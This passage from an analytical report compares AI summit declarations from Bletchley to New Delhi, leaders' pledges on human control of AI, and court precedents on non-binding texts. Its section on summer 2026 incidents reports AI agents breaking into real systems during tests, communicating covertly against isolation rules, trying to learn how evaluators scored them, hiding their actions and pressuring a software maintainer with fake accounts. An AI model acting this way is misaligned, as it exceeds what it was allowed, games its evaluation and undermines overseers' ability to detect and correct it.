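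Britain's objection was almost the opposite. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a government spokesperson, who said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied following Washington, saying "this isn't about the US". Five months later Twycross (2025), a government minister in the House of Lords, gave the same two reasons in a letter to another peer. She added that Britain had agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

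Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

Birtwistle's point is less damaging than it sounds, because the British complaint was about omissions. In Seoul, with Britain as co-chair, ministers had discussed weapons in the hands of terrorists and models that evade oversight, but in Paris they discussed neither. A footnote limits the Paris statement to civil uses of AI, but that doesn't explain the omissions, because earlier summits had taken the same approach. Britain had a reasonable case on the text alone, although its behaviour a year later makes that case harder to believe.

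### New Delhi: "secure and trusted AI"

India organised the February 2026 summit around seven themes, which it called "chakras", including access to AI resources, skills, energy efficiency and economic growth. The final text, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), contains none of the words "risk", "safety", "safe", "harm", "frontier" or "control".

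The New Delhi declaration comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk in a short passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI". It replaces the earlier phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" with "secure, trustworthy and robust". Britain had made a similar change a few days after the Paris summit, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The New Delhi passage mentions no grave dangers, although "security" can cover them, including the weapons that ministers had named in Seoul. It gives the purpose of secure AI as "building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits".

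One phrase from Bletchley remained in the New Delhi text, but the wording around it was softer. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding" of frontier AI's potential risks was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

The most frequent qualifier is "voluntary", which appears ten times, three of them in "voluntary and non-binding". It describes a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of safety and trust tools called the Trusted AI Commons, a network of scientific institutions and several sets of principles. The endorsers usually "take note of" or "recognize" these projects, and never "affirm" or "resolve" anything. Since the whole declaration is non-binding, calling its parts voluntary has no further legal effect. But the word reassures governments that fear being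 held to even a political expectation, as does a promise to respect "national sovereignty" while seeking a shared understanding.

The drafting history again shows no late weakening of the text. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, is almost identical to the final version. Editors corrected "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", added a comma and changed the spelling of "centered". The draft already contained all ten uses of "voluntary". Because it was a revision, governments may have negotiated away stronger wording before that date, but they did not do so at the summit.

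*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute as saying that delegates in New Delhi discussed loss of control and national security "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. Companies made separate pledges with "frontier" in the title, but these concerned publishing data on how people use AI and testing models in neglected languages, not extreme risks.

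This time the United States and Britain both joined. Britain's decision fits poorly with the reasons its ministers gave after Paris. They had found the Paris statement inadequate on global governance and national security, but the New Delhi text mentions neither and has only a short passage on the security of AI systems. The government may have valued good relations with India, or thought a vaguer text was not worth a dispute. But Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, which makes its claim to have acted independently in Paris less persuasive.

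### How many endorsed the New Delhi declaration?

Reports give totals of 88, 89, 90 and 91 endorsers for the New Delhi Declaration, and these can all be right because the list grew. According to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), India's technology ministry counted 88 endorsers on 21 February and then added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) breaks the 88 down into 86 countries and two international organisations.

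According to the embassy's list, the two organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. The list has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not yet Costa Rica or Guatemala. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives a figure of 89 countries and the EU, and adding the agricultural fund brings this to the final total of 91.

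Sources disagree on how many countries signed the Paris statement. The Élysée's first release numbers 58 countries but lists Estonia twice, so the correct count was 57. The list also includes international bodies, research institutes, campaign groups and one AI company, Hugging Face. The BBC reported 60 countries and CSIS 61 "countries and regional blocs". The Élysée had said that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, which may explain part of the difference.

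### The texts side by side

The table shows whether each word appears anywhere in a text, and counts only the countries that endorsed that text when it was first published. The EU endorsed all five texts.

| | Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Seoul leaders, May 2024 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, Feb 2025 | New Delhi, Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "catastrophic" | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| "severe" | No | No | Yes | No | No |
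| "frontier" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "control" | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| "existential" | No | No | No | No | No |
| "risk" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Once | No |
| Countries | 28 | 10 | 27 | 57 | 86 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A search for single words can mislead. The Seoul ministers' statement is marked "no" for "control" because it doesn't use the word, but it describes losing control of AI in more detail than any of the other statements.

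The United Nations had meanwhile won wider support than any summit. In March 2024 the General Assembly, which has 193 member states, adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The leaders in Seoul welcomed its adoption "by consensus" and credited it with strengthening the global understanding that AI needs safeguards. The resolution is mostly about development and human rights and contains no warning of catastrophe, which fits the idea that broad support requires mild wording. However, adoption by consensus involves no vote, so a government could go along by staying silent, whereas at a summit each one has to put its name on a list.

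### Did support grow because the content thinned?

The two texts with the least about extreme risk have the most endorsers. CSIS made the growth in signatories look steeper by comparing 29 at Bletchley with 11 in Seoul and 61 in Paris, counting only the leaders' declaration for Seoul. That declaration is an exception to the pattern, since it is mild but has the fewest endorsers.

The Bletchley declaration had few endorsers because few countries attended, and much of the later growth in endorsements came from wider attendance. Britain capped the Bletchley summit at 100 people from about 30 countries, according to CSIS, while France brought in more than 1,000 from over 100. All 28 countries represented at Bletchley endorsed the declaration, whereas the 57 endorsers in Paris were little more than half of the countries with participants. Support may well have fallen as a share of the countries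 present, although some of the Paris participants were researchers or executives rather than officials.

The list of countries that endorsed the New Delhi text supports the same conclusion. It includes 26 of the 28 original Bletchley countries, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. The other 60 endorsing countries, including Russia, had not been at Bletchley, and few of them had to decide whether to accept the word "catastrophic". Some might have refused, but China's record suggests that the word was not a major obstacle, because China accepted it at Bletchley and then did not join the Seoul statement that omitted it.

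The hosts' priorities explain the fading of risk language better than the change of government in Washington does. Britain wanted a summit about safety, France wanted one about adoption and investment, and India wanted AI resources to reach poorer countries. France also announced more than €109 billion of investment commitments. The shift began before Trump took office. Both Seoul texts, which the Biden administration endorsed in May 2024, already call the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" and place innovation and inclusivity beside safety. Trump had been in office for 17 days when the EU's governments approved the Paris text, so his officials had little time to remove the language of severe risk. If they had removed it, they would have had less reason to reject the text.

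American influence is easier to see in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his address there, and his government then endorsed a declaration that does not mention governance. The declaration also omits "inclusive", "diversity", "sustainable" and "human rights", which all appear in the Paris statement. India's own priorities do not easily explain these omissions, since it had built the summit around wider access to AI and had good reason to call its aims inclusive. No published draft shows who asked for the omissions, but they match the reported American objections to the Paris text closely enough to suggest that drafters traded content for support. They also suggest that drafters gave up mostly language on rights and governance in New Delhi, because the warnings about extreme risk had been dropped a year earlier.

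## What do leaders commit to when they say AI must stay under human control?

The word "catastrophic" disappeared from the summit declarations after Bletchley, but between November 2024 and November 2026 presidents and prime ministers said repeatedly elsewhere that AI must stay under human control. Hardly anyone disagrees, partly because "human control" can mean one officer approving a missile launch or an international body deciding who may build the next model.

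### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their written accounts of the meeting. The presidents also called for prudence in developing military AI, but only the nuclear commitment is precise enough to check a government's conduct against.

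The commitment to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons is precise because it covers only that decision. Very few people in either country have the authority to make it, and nobody disputes what a nuclear weapon is. A government would break the commitment if it built a system that could launch one without a person deciding to. A promise to act "as appropriate", like the one at Bletchley, is too vague for anyone to tell whether a government has broken it.

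The commitment also required little of either leader. The United States, Britain and France had each made it in 2022, and American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Neither Biden nor Xi had an obvious reason to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, so the Lima statement probably recorded what both already intended.

Even this statement leaves a large gap, because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. Suppose an AI early-warning system reports incoming missiles and recommends a counter-strike, and a president has six minutes to respond. If the president approves the strike, a human has kept control of the decision, even though everything the president knows about the attack came from the system. The two governments also did not agree on a way to check each other's launch systems.

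### The incidents of summer 2026

By September 2026 leaders were worrying about how the models themselves behaved. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mostly to be trying to learn how the evaluators scored the test.

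*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

Eastern Eye reported that in tests of advanced models by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, models had attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hidden their actions without instructions to do so. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) that in one test in July, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. It said no harm resulted.

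In these cases people had set the task, and the models pursued it in ways nobody had asked for. That is a limited loss of control, far from the permanent kind that some researchers fear. But it happened during testing, when developers are supposed to discover dangerous behaviour safely. After the Hugging Face break-in, a member of the UK Parliament wrote to ministers to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

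### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Alexander Stubb, President of Finland, published the Call on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. It is less than a page long and names no company or model, but the signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They were pointing to things that models had already done, whereas governments at Bletchley and Seoul had described what models might do one day.

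The leaders who signed the Call also used firmer language than the negotiators at Bletchley, who had changed "must be designed" to "should be designed". The Call uses "must" four times, including in its central sentence: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." It does not define direction, oversight or control. It refers to "serious risks to safety and security" but does not mention catastrophe or extinction.

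They made three requests:

- **Companies** should develop open safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to judge the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
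- **UN member states** should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The word "mandatory" is odd here, because nobody who signed the Call committed to making anything mandatory. The leaders addressed the request to companies, which can make testing compulsory for their own staff but can drop the rule whenever they like. Only a government can make testing mandatory in the usual sense. Every one of the leaders could have proposed a testing law at home, but the request to governments does not mention legislation. An AFP report, The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), described the leaders as urging "binding safety measures". That may well be what they wanted, but they did not say who should make the measures binding.

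The Call's request for an international institution goes further than anything in the summit declarations, although the request is only to "explore" one. The Call would also require states at least to meet if a threshold of severe risk were crossed, whereas ministers at Seoul planned to identify such thresholds but attached no consequence to crossing them.

### Who signed the Call

The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Most of the others were heads of state or government, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Kenya and Singapore. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stubb's office left the statement open for other leaders to endorse.

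The first list of signatories included none of the countries that had hosted or co-chaired the four AI summits (Britain, South Korea, France and India). The absence of the United States and China matters more. A United Nations scientific panel found that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The leaders who signed the Call were therefore mostly asking for restraint from companies based in other countries. The EU signatories have some legal power over those companies, because the EU's AI Act sets duties for firms that sell general-purpose models in the EU, including American ones.

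Britain's absence is harder to explain, given its history of pressing for AI safety. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke at the United Nations the next day and promised to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. Three weeks later, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hoped to work with the industry to establish good practice that formal technical standards could later draw on. If that was already the government's view in September, the word "mandatory" may have been enough to stop Burnham from signing the Call.

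### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

The United States and China announced channels for dialogue when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. DigiChina's specialist assessment of the visit, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, examined the "uncertain promise" of those channels.

Xi made a state visit to Washington in September. On the 24th, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi had urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. Two days later, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) called this no major breakthrough, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

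An incident channel is a modest and sensible goal. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack by the American state. The channel is a way to limit the damage when control fails, and it does not oblige either government to keep AI under control. It could still be more useful than a general promise that control will never fail.

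The two governments described the September visit differently. The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". (Most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for the whole technology.) Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, led its report of the closing day, *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), with a promise to build a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity".

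### What officials reported from Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 at a summit of Pacific Rim economies in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described much the same split as in September, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi asking for AI to remain under human control.

In a television interview the next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he was right, they had extended the Lima commitment from nuclear weapons to all of warfare.

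But a moment later Bessent described the agreement as covering only "major military actions", and later still he said it meant that no major operation should be launched "without a human being involved". An agreement about every military decision would cover an AI system that picks out a single truck as a target, but one about launching major operations would not, since a general could approve a campaign and then leave software to choose the targets. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since a person can be involved just by watching a screen.

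*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) noted that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) added that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

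| Meeting | What both governments announced | What rests on one side's account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents; faster work on military crisis communications | The White House: the leaders adopted the term "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No joint text on human control | Bessent: humans take part in military decisions; Trump: "joint guardrails"; China: AI "always under human control" |

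The American version of the Shenzhen understanding is fairly specific, but it comes from an interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. China's version applies to all AI and would be almost impossible to break. Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but Beijing could later say truthfully that it never published the promise he described. Until both governments put that promise in writing, the two-year-old nuclear statement remains the stronger commitment.

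US domestic policy also gives some reason for caution. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has for years required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean a person must approve each strike. Tanner and colleagues report that Trump ordered an update of that directive in a June 2026 memorandum. In the same memorandum, he ordered officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company that kept insisting on human approval of every strike could therefore lose its contract.

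### The American case against global governance

At the United Nations in September 2025, five months before the New Delhi summit, Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (quoted in Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*). A year later, Trump wrote on social media that the only control or guardrails AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that America had one (ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)).

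A more serious version of the post's position is that voters can remove a president, while an international regulator would answer to no electorate and would give other governments, including hostile ones, a say over American companies. The administration also sees American leadership in AI as a form of safety. Bessent argued that keeping the technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

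China's plans give the Americans another reason for suspicion. Xi has combined appeals for human control with a campaign for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. To American officials, "global governance" can look like a choice between United Nations bodies and a Chinese one, none of which the United States controls.

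The administration opposes creating a new international body, but it does not object to joint statements as such or leave developers entirely alone. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that American officials pressed the G20 in September to create no new institutions for governing AI. Stan thought this argument effective because it was about procedure, and without a body to write rules there is no need to argue about what the rules should be. In June, the administration and 34 other countries signed a pro-growth statement on "AI opportunity". Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, but the order rules out any licensing system.

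The American case is weak on harm that crosses borders. A president can supervise American companies, but a break-in by an AI agent may start in one country and do its damage in another. Trump's government acknowledged this when it agreed to an incident channel with China. Trump's argument also depends on how good the president is, which is a strange thing to rely on for a technology that will outlast any presidency.

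### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of British MPs that the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

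- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public hear about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

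Burnham was acting on a four-page letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. They wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

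The letter also indicated how far the process had gone. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding their shares in the company, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

De Zoete and Burnikell believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they were "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham repeated the caveat to the MPs but then dropped it, saying "we're at the tipping point". The directors were firmer about the limits of current methods. Faisal reports that they told Burnham nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

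If nobody knows how to make AI reliably do what people want, a government that commits to the first guardrail is promising something it cannot yet deliver. Taken literally, the guardrail would be a reason to stop building more capable systems until somebody finds a method, but Burnham did not propose stopping. The guardrail makes more sense as an aim, with incident reporting and independent checks as the parts that governments could adopt in 2027.

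Burnham's guardrails, like the September Call, include outside evaluation and incident reporting. They are weaker in that he did not ask for mandatory testing, capability thresholds or an international institution. He may have left these out deliberately, since the compact would need the agreement of an American president who rejects new institutions.

Burnham also pointed to a recent cyberattack that had forced some services offline at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The attackers had apparently used AI tools. This example supports the guardrail about bad actors but has little to do with human control. If criminals or a foreign state directed the attack, the AI was under human control throughout, and the people controlling it caused the harm.

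### The G20 timetable

The next G20 leaders' summit is in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). Before then, the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Burnham hopes to have the compact agreed at the following summit, in Manchester in November 2027.

The G20 summit in Miami is not a promising start. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites unnamed sources who complained as early as July that Washington had stripped the agenda of substance. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the summit, and their private conversation could matter more for human control of AI than anything the full group adopts.

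G20 leaders normally adopt declarations by consensus, but only five of the group's 19 member countries had a leader or minister among the first signatories of the Call: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. China may also object to Burnham's language, since Xi could hardly endorse the principle that AI's "future must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

The timetable is also slow for the danger Burnham described. The United Nations' scientific panel found that AI agents' capacity to do software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. At that rate, this capacity would grow three- to eightfold in the year before the Manchester summit. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until then to act. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) thought the timeline could shift dramatically,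 judging by the prime minister's first four months in office.

### What "human control" can mean

"Human control" can refer to at least four different abilities, and a government can have one without the others.

| Kind of control | What people can do | Where leaders have promised or discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Decide before the AI system acts | Lima, for nuclear weapons; Bessent's account of Shenzhen, loosely |
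| Intervention | Notice that a system is going wrong and correct it | The first Manchester guardrail; "oversight" in the Call |
| Shutdown | Stop a system completely, including any copies | Nowhere explicitly |
| Governance | Decide who may build which systems, and on what terms | The Call's proposed institution; rejected internationally by Kratsios, and claimed for the president by Trump |

China's phrase "always under human control" could refer to any of the four. ABC News reported that Burnham hopes for human control "at every level" of AI development, which could also refer to any of them.

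Human approval works for rare, important decisions such as a nuclear launch, but it is impractical for the ordinary use of AI agents, which may take thousands of small actions in an hour. Nobody could have approved every step that 1,200 of OpenAI's agents took in July. If a company required approval anyway, its staff would soon click "yes" without reading and would have no real control over the agents.

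Intervention is more realistic, but it depends on somebody noticing in time. The agents in the July evaluation used a message board their developers had not approved, and other models have hidden their actions during tests. Even a perfect override button is no help if the system's activity looks normal to its supervisor. So the Manchester guardrail sensibly includes being able to "tell when it is going wrong" as well as to step in.

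None of these statements mentions shutdown, which is surprising, since many people would understand control to mean the ability to shut a system down. Leaders may have assumed that stepping in includes switching it off. But a strict duty to be able to shut down every frontier model would forbid companies from publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once weights are published, anyone can download and run a copy, and the company can never recall them all. Publishing weights is common among China's leading developers and has defenders in many other countries.

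Governance is the most contentious kind of control because it concerns which humans are in charge. Trump, Xi and Burnham can all say that humans must control AI while disagreeing about who those humans should be. Trump wants a national president to have the final say, Xi leads a one-party state that is building its own international organisation, and Burnham speaks of elected governments. A dictator who used obedient AI systems to watch and punish a whole population would have the first three kinds of control in full.

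## Can a declaration that is not law still have legal consequences?

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, has never ruled on a declaration about AI. But it has decided whether other informal texts, including a press communiqué and the minutes of a meeting, bound the governments involved. Even when a text is not binding, judges may use it as evidence of what governments believe the law to be, or of which dangers they knew about.

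### The communiqué and the minutes

In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and discussed their rival claims to the Aegean seabed. They then gave the press a joint communiqué, neither signed nor initialled, which said they had decided that the International Court of Justice should resolve the dispute. Greece brought a case on its own the following year, arguing that the communiqué gave the Court jurisdiction.

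The International Court of Justice (1978) rejected this argument by 12 votes to 2. It knew of no rule that prevents a joint communiqué from being an international agreement, so it judged the text by its "actual terms" and the "particular circumstances" in which the two governments drew it up, rather than by its label.

Greece stressed that the French original used words of decision and obligation, but the circumstances weighed against its reading. For months Turkey had said it would go to court only jointly with Greece, under a special agreement defining the questions. Even after the Brussels meeting, Greece had described such an agreement as "necessary". The judges thought it unlikely that Turkey's prime minister had made such a large concession in "such wide and imprecise terms".

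The Court ruled only that the communiqué did not let Greece sue alone, and left the two governments to work out any other implications. The *Separate Opinion of Judge Tarazi* states that the communiqué need not lose all legal value just because it lacked the form of a treaty.

The minutes came from a meeting in Doha in December 1990, where the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed a short text. In it they reaffirmed earlier agreements, gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to mediate a dispute over islands and sea boundaries, and said that Qatar and Bahrain could then take the dispute to the Court. Qatar did so in July 1991. Bahrain objected that the minutes merely recorded a discussion. Its foreign minister said he had been willing to sign a statement of political understanding, and that under Bahrain's constitution he could not have bound the country by his signature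 alone.

In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice held by 15 votes to 1 that the minutes the ministers had signed were a binding agreement. The judges wrote that the minutes "enumerate the commitments to which the Parties have consented". They saw no need to ask what the ministers had privately intended. Bahrain's minister had signed such a text, so he could not say later that he had meant something weaker. When lawyers say that a text binds if governments intended it to, they therefore mean an intention that a judge can find in the words and the circumstances.

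### Is the Bletchley Declaration binding?

| | Brussels communiqué, 1975 | Doha minutes, 1990 | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the text | None | Three foreign ministers | None; a list of "the countries represented" |
| Main verb | "decided" | "agreed" | "affirm", "resolve" |
| Most definite commitment | The Court will resolve the seabed dispute | Mediation first, then the Court | Support for a network of safety research |
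| Deadline | None | May 1991 | None |
| Binding? | Not as a basis for Greece to sue alone | Yes | Almost certainly not |

The title settles nothing, and nor does the label "policy paper" on the British government's website.

The terms matter much more. The Bletchley governments' word, "resolve", is close in meaning to "decided", which was not enough to establish a binding commitment in Greece's case. They also resolved to do things that a judge could hardly enforce. Nobody could say when a government has failed to "intensify and sustain" its cooperation, whereas Qatar and Bahrain had named a court, a dispute and a month.

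In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice interpreted the Paris Agreement, which is a treaty. (An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a United Nations body and is not binding.) The Court held that clauses in which the parties "recognize" or "acknowledge" something create no obligation, although they "reflect a common understanding" of the problem and help judges interpret the binding clauses. If such wording creates no duty in a treaty, it can hardly create one in a declaration that is not law. Most of what the Bletchley governments wrote about risk uses this kind of wording.

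One clause of the Paris Agreement says that each party "shall, as appropriate," plan for adapting to climate change. The Court found this clause binding and said that a state must use its best efforts to comply. When "as appropriate" follows "shall", it therefore gives governments less room to avoid an obligation than it seems to, but the phrase never follows "shall" in the Bletchley Declaration.

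The circumstances give a little support to the view that the declaration was meant to be binding. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called it a "landmark agreement", and a note on the official text says that New Zealand "joined the commitment". But the governments made no provision for ratification or entry into force, and when they left frontier risk out of the Paris statement 15 months later, nobody seems to have called the omission a breach.

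### When a president's word was enough

A government can also bind itself by a public statement, without any agreement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part in the case. But in July 1974 its president told a press conference that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last, and in October the defence minister said there would be none in 1975.

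The International Court of Justice (1974) held that France had bound itself through its public statements, although Australia's attorney-general thought they fell "far short of an undertaking". The judges said that a public declaration is binding if the state intends to be bound by it, whether or not it is in writing and even if no other state accepts it or gives anything in return. Other states may rely on the declaration and insist that the government keep to it.

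The Court then ended the case without deciding whether the tests had been lawful. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the judgments, suggests that the nuclear powers might well have ignored a ruling against them.

The Court limited this precedent by saying that judges should interpret a statement restrictively when it would limit a state's freedom of action. The French statements were binding even under this rule, because they concerned one activity that France alone controlled and that the whole world could detect. At Bletchley, governments described a danger and promised to cooperate on it, but none named anything it would stop doing, so a restrictive reading would leave almost nothing to enforce.

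The Lima statement on nuclear weapons comes closer to creating a legal duty, since two presidents made it and it covers one specific decision. But they affirmed a principle, and a court might well conclude that neither meant to bind his country legally. A court would be more likely to hold a president to an announcement that "no company here will release a frontier model before our institute has tested it".

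### Declarations as evidence of customary law

Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. Proving such a rule takes evidence of both the practice and the belief, and lawyers call the belief *opinio juris*. Declarations are mostly useful as evidence of the belief.

The leading example is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States over American support for the Contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The Court had to decide whether customary law bans the use of force between states. It relied partly on a non-binding declaration that the General Assembly had adopted in 1970, holding that states' adoption of the text "affords an indication of their opinio juris", meaning their belief that the rule is legally binding.

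The International Court of Justice quoted that passage in its climate opinion and applied the same reasoning to the duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. It cited two non-binding declarations, from Stockholm in 1972 and Rio in 1992, as well as several treaties and state practice, and concluded that the duty is now customary law. So a non-binding declaration can contribute to a binding rule, but these two were decades old and were only part of the evidence.

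The Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons shows how resolutions can fail to become law. The General Assembly had passed a series of resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal. The judges accepted that resolutions can be evidence of a rule, depending on their content and how states adopted them, and that a series of them may show states coming to accept a rule as law. But many states had voted against the nuclear resolutions or abstained, and the nuclear powers still relied on deterrence. The Court called the resolutions "a clear sign of deep concern" but held that they did not establish a ban.

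The Bletchley Declaration is also a sign of concern, and no country present refused to endorse it. But its endorsers did not say that international law requires or forbids anything, so it is poor evidence of a legal belief. The later summits weaken the case that such a belief is forming, because the 2023 declaration used the word "catastrophic" and the New Delhi text did not mention risk at all.

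State practice is missing too. A customary duty to test frontier models before release would form only if the states with leading developers required testing, objected when other states did not, and did both because they thought international law obliged them to. The EU's AI Act regulates these companies, but legislators may have adopted it purely as a matter of policy. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so a custom seems unlikely to form against the practice of either.

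### Foreseeability and due diligence

Declarations may be most useful legally in disputes about negligence. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court said a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. The court later developed a related duty to prevent significant environmental harm beyond a state's borders.

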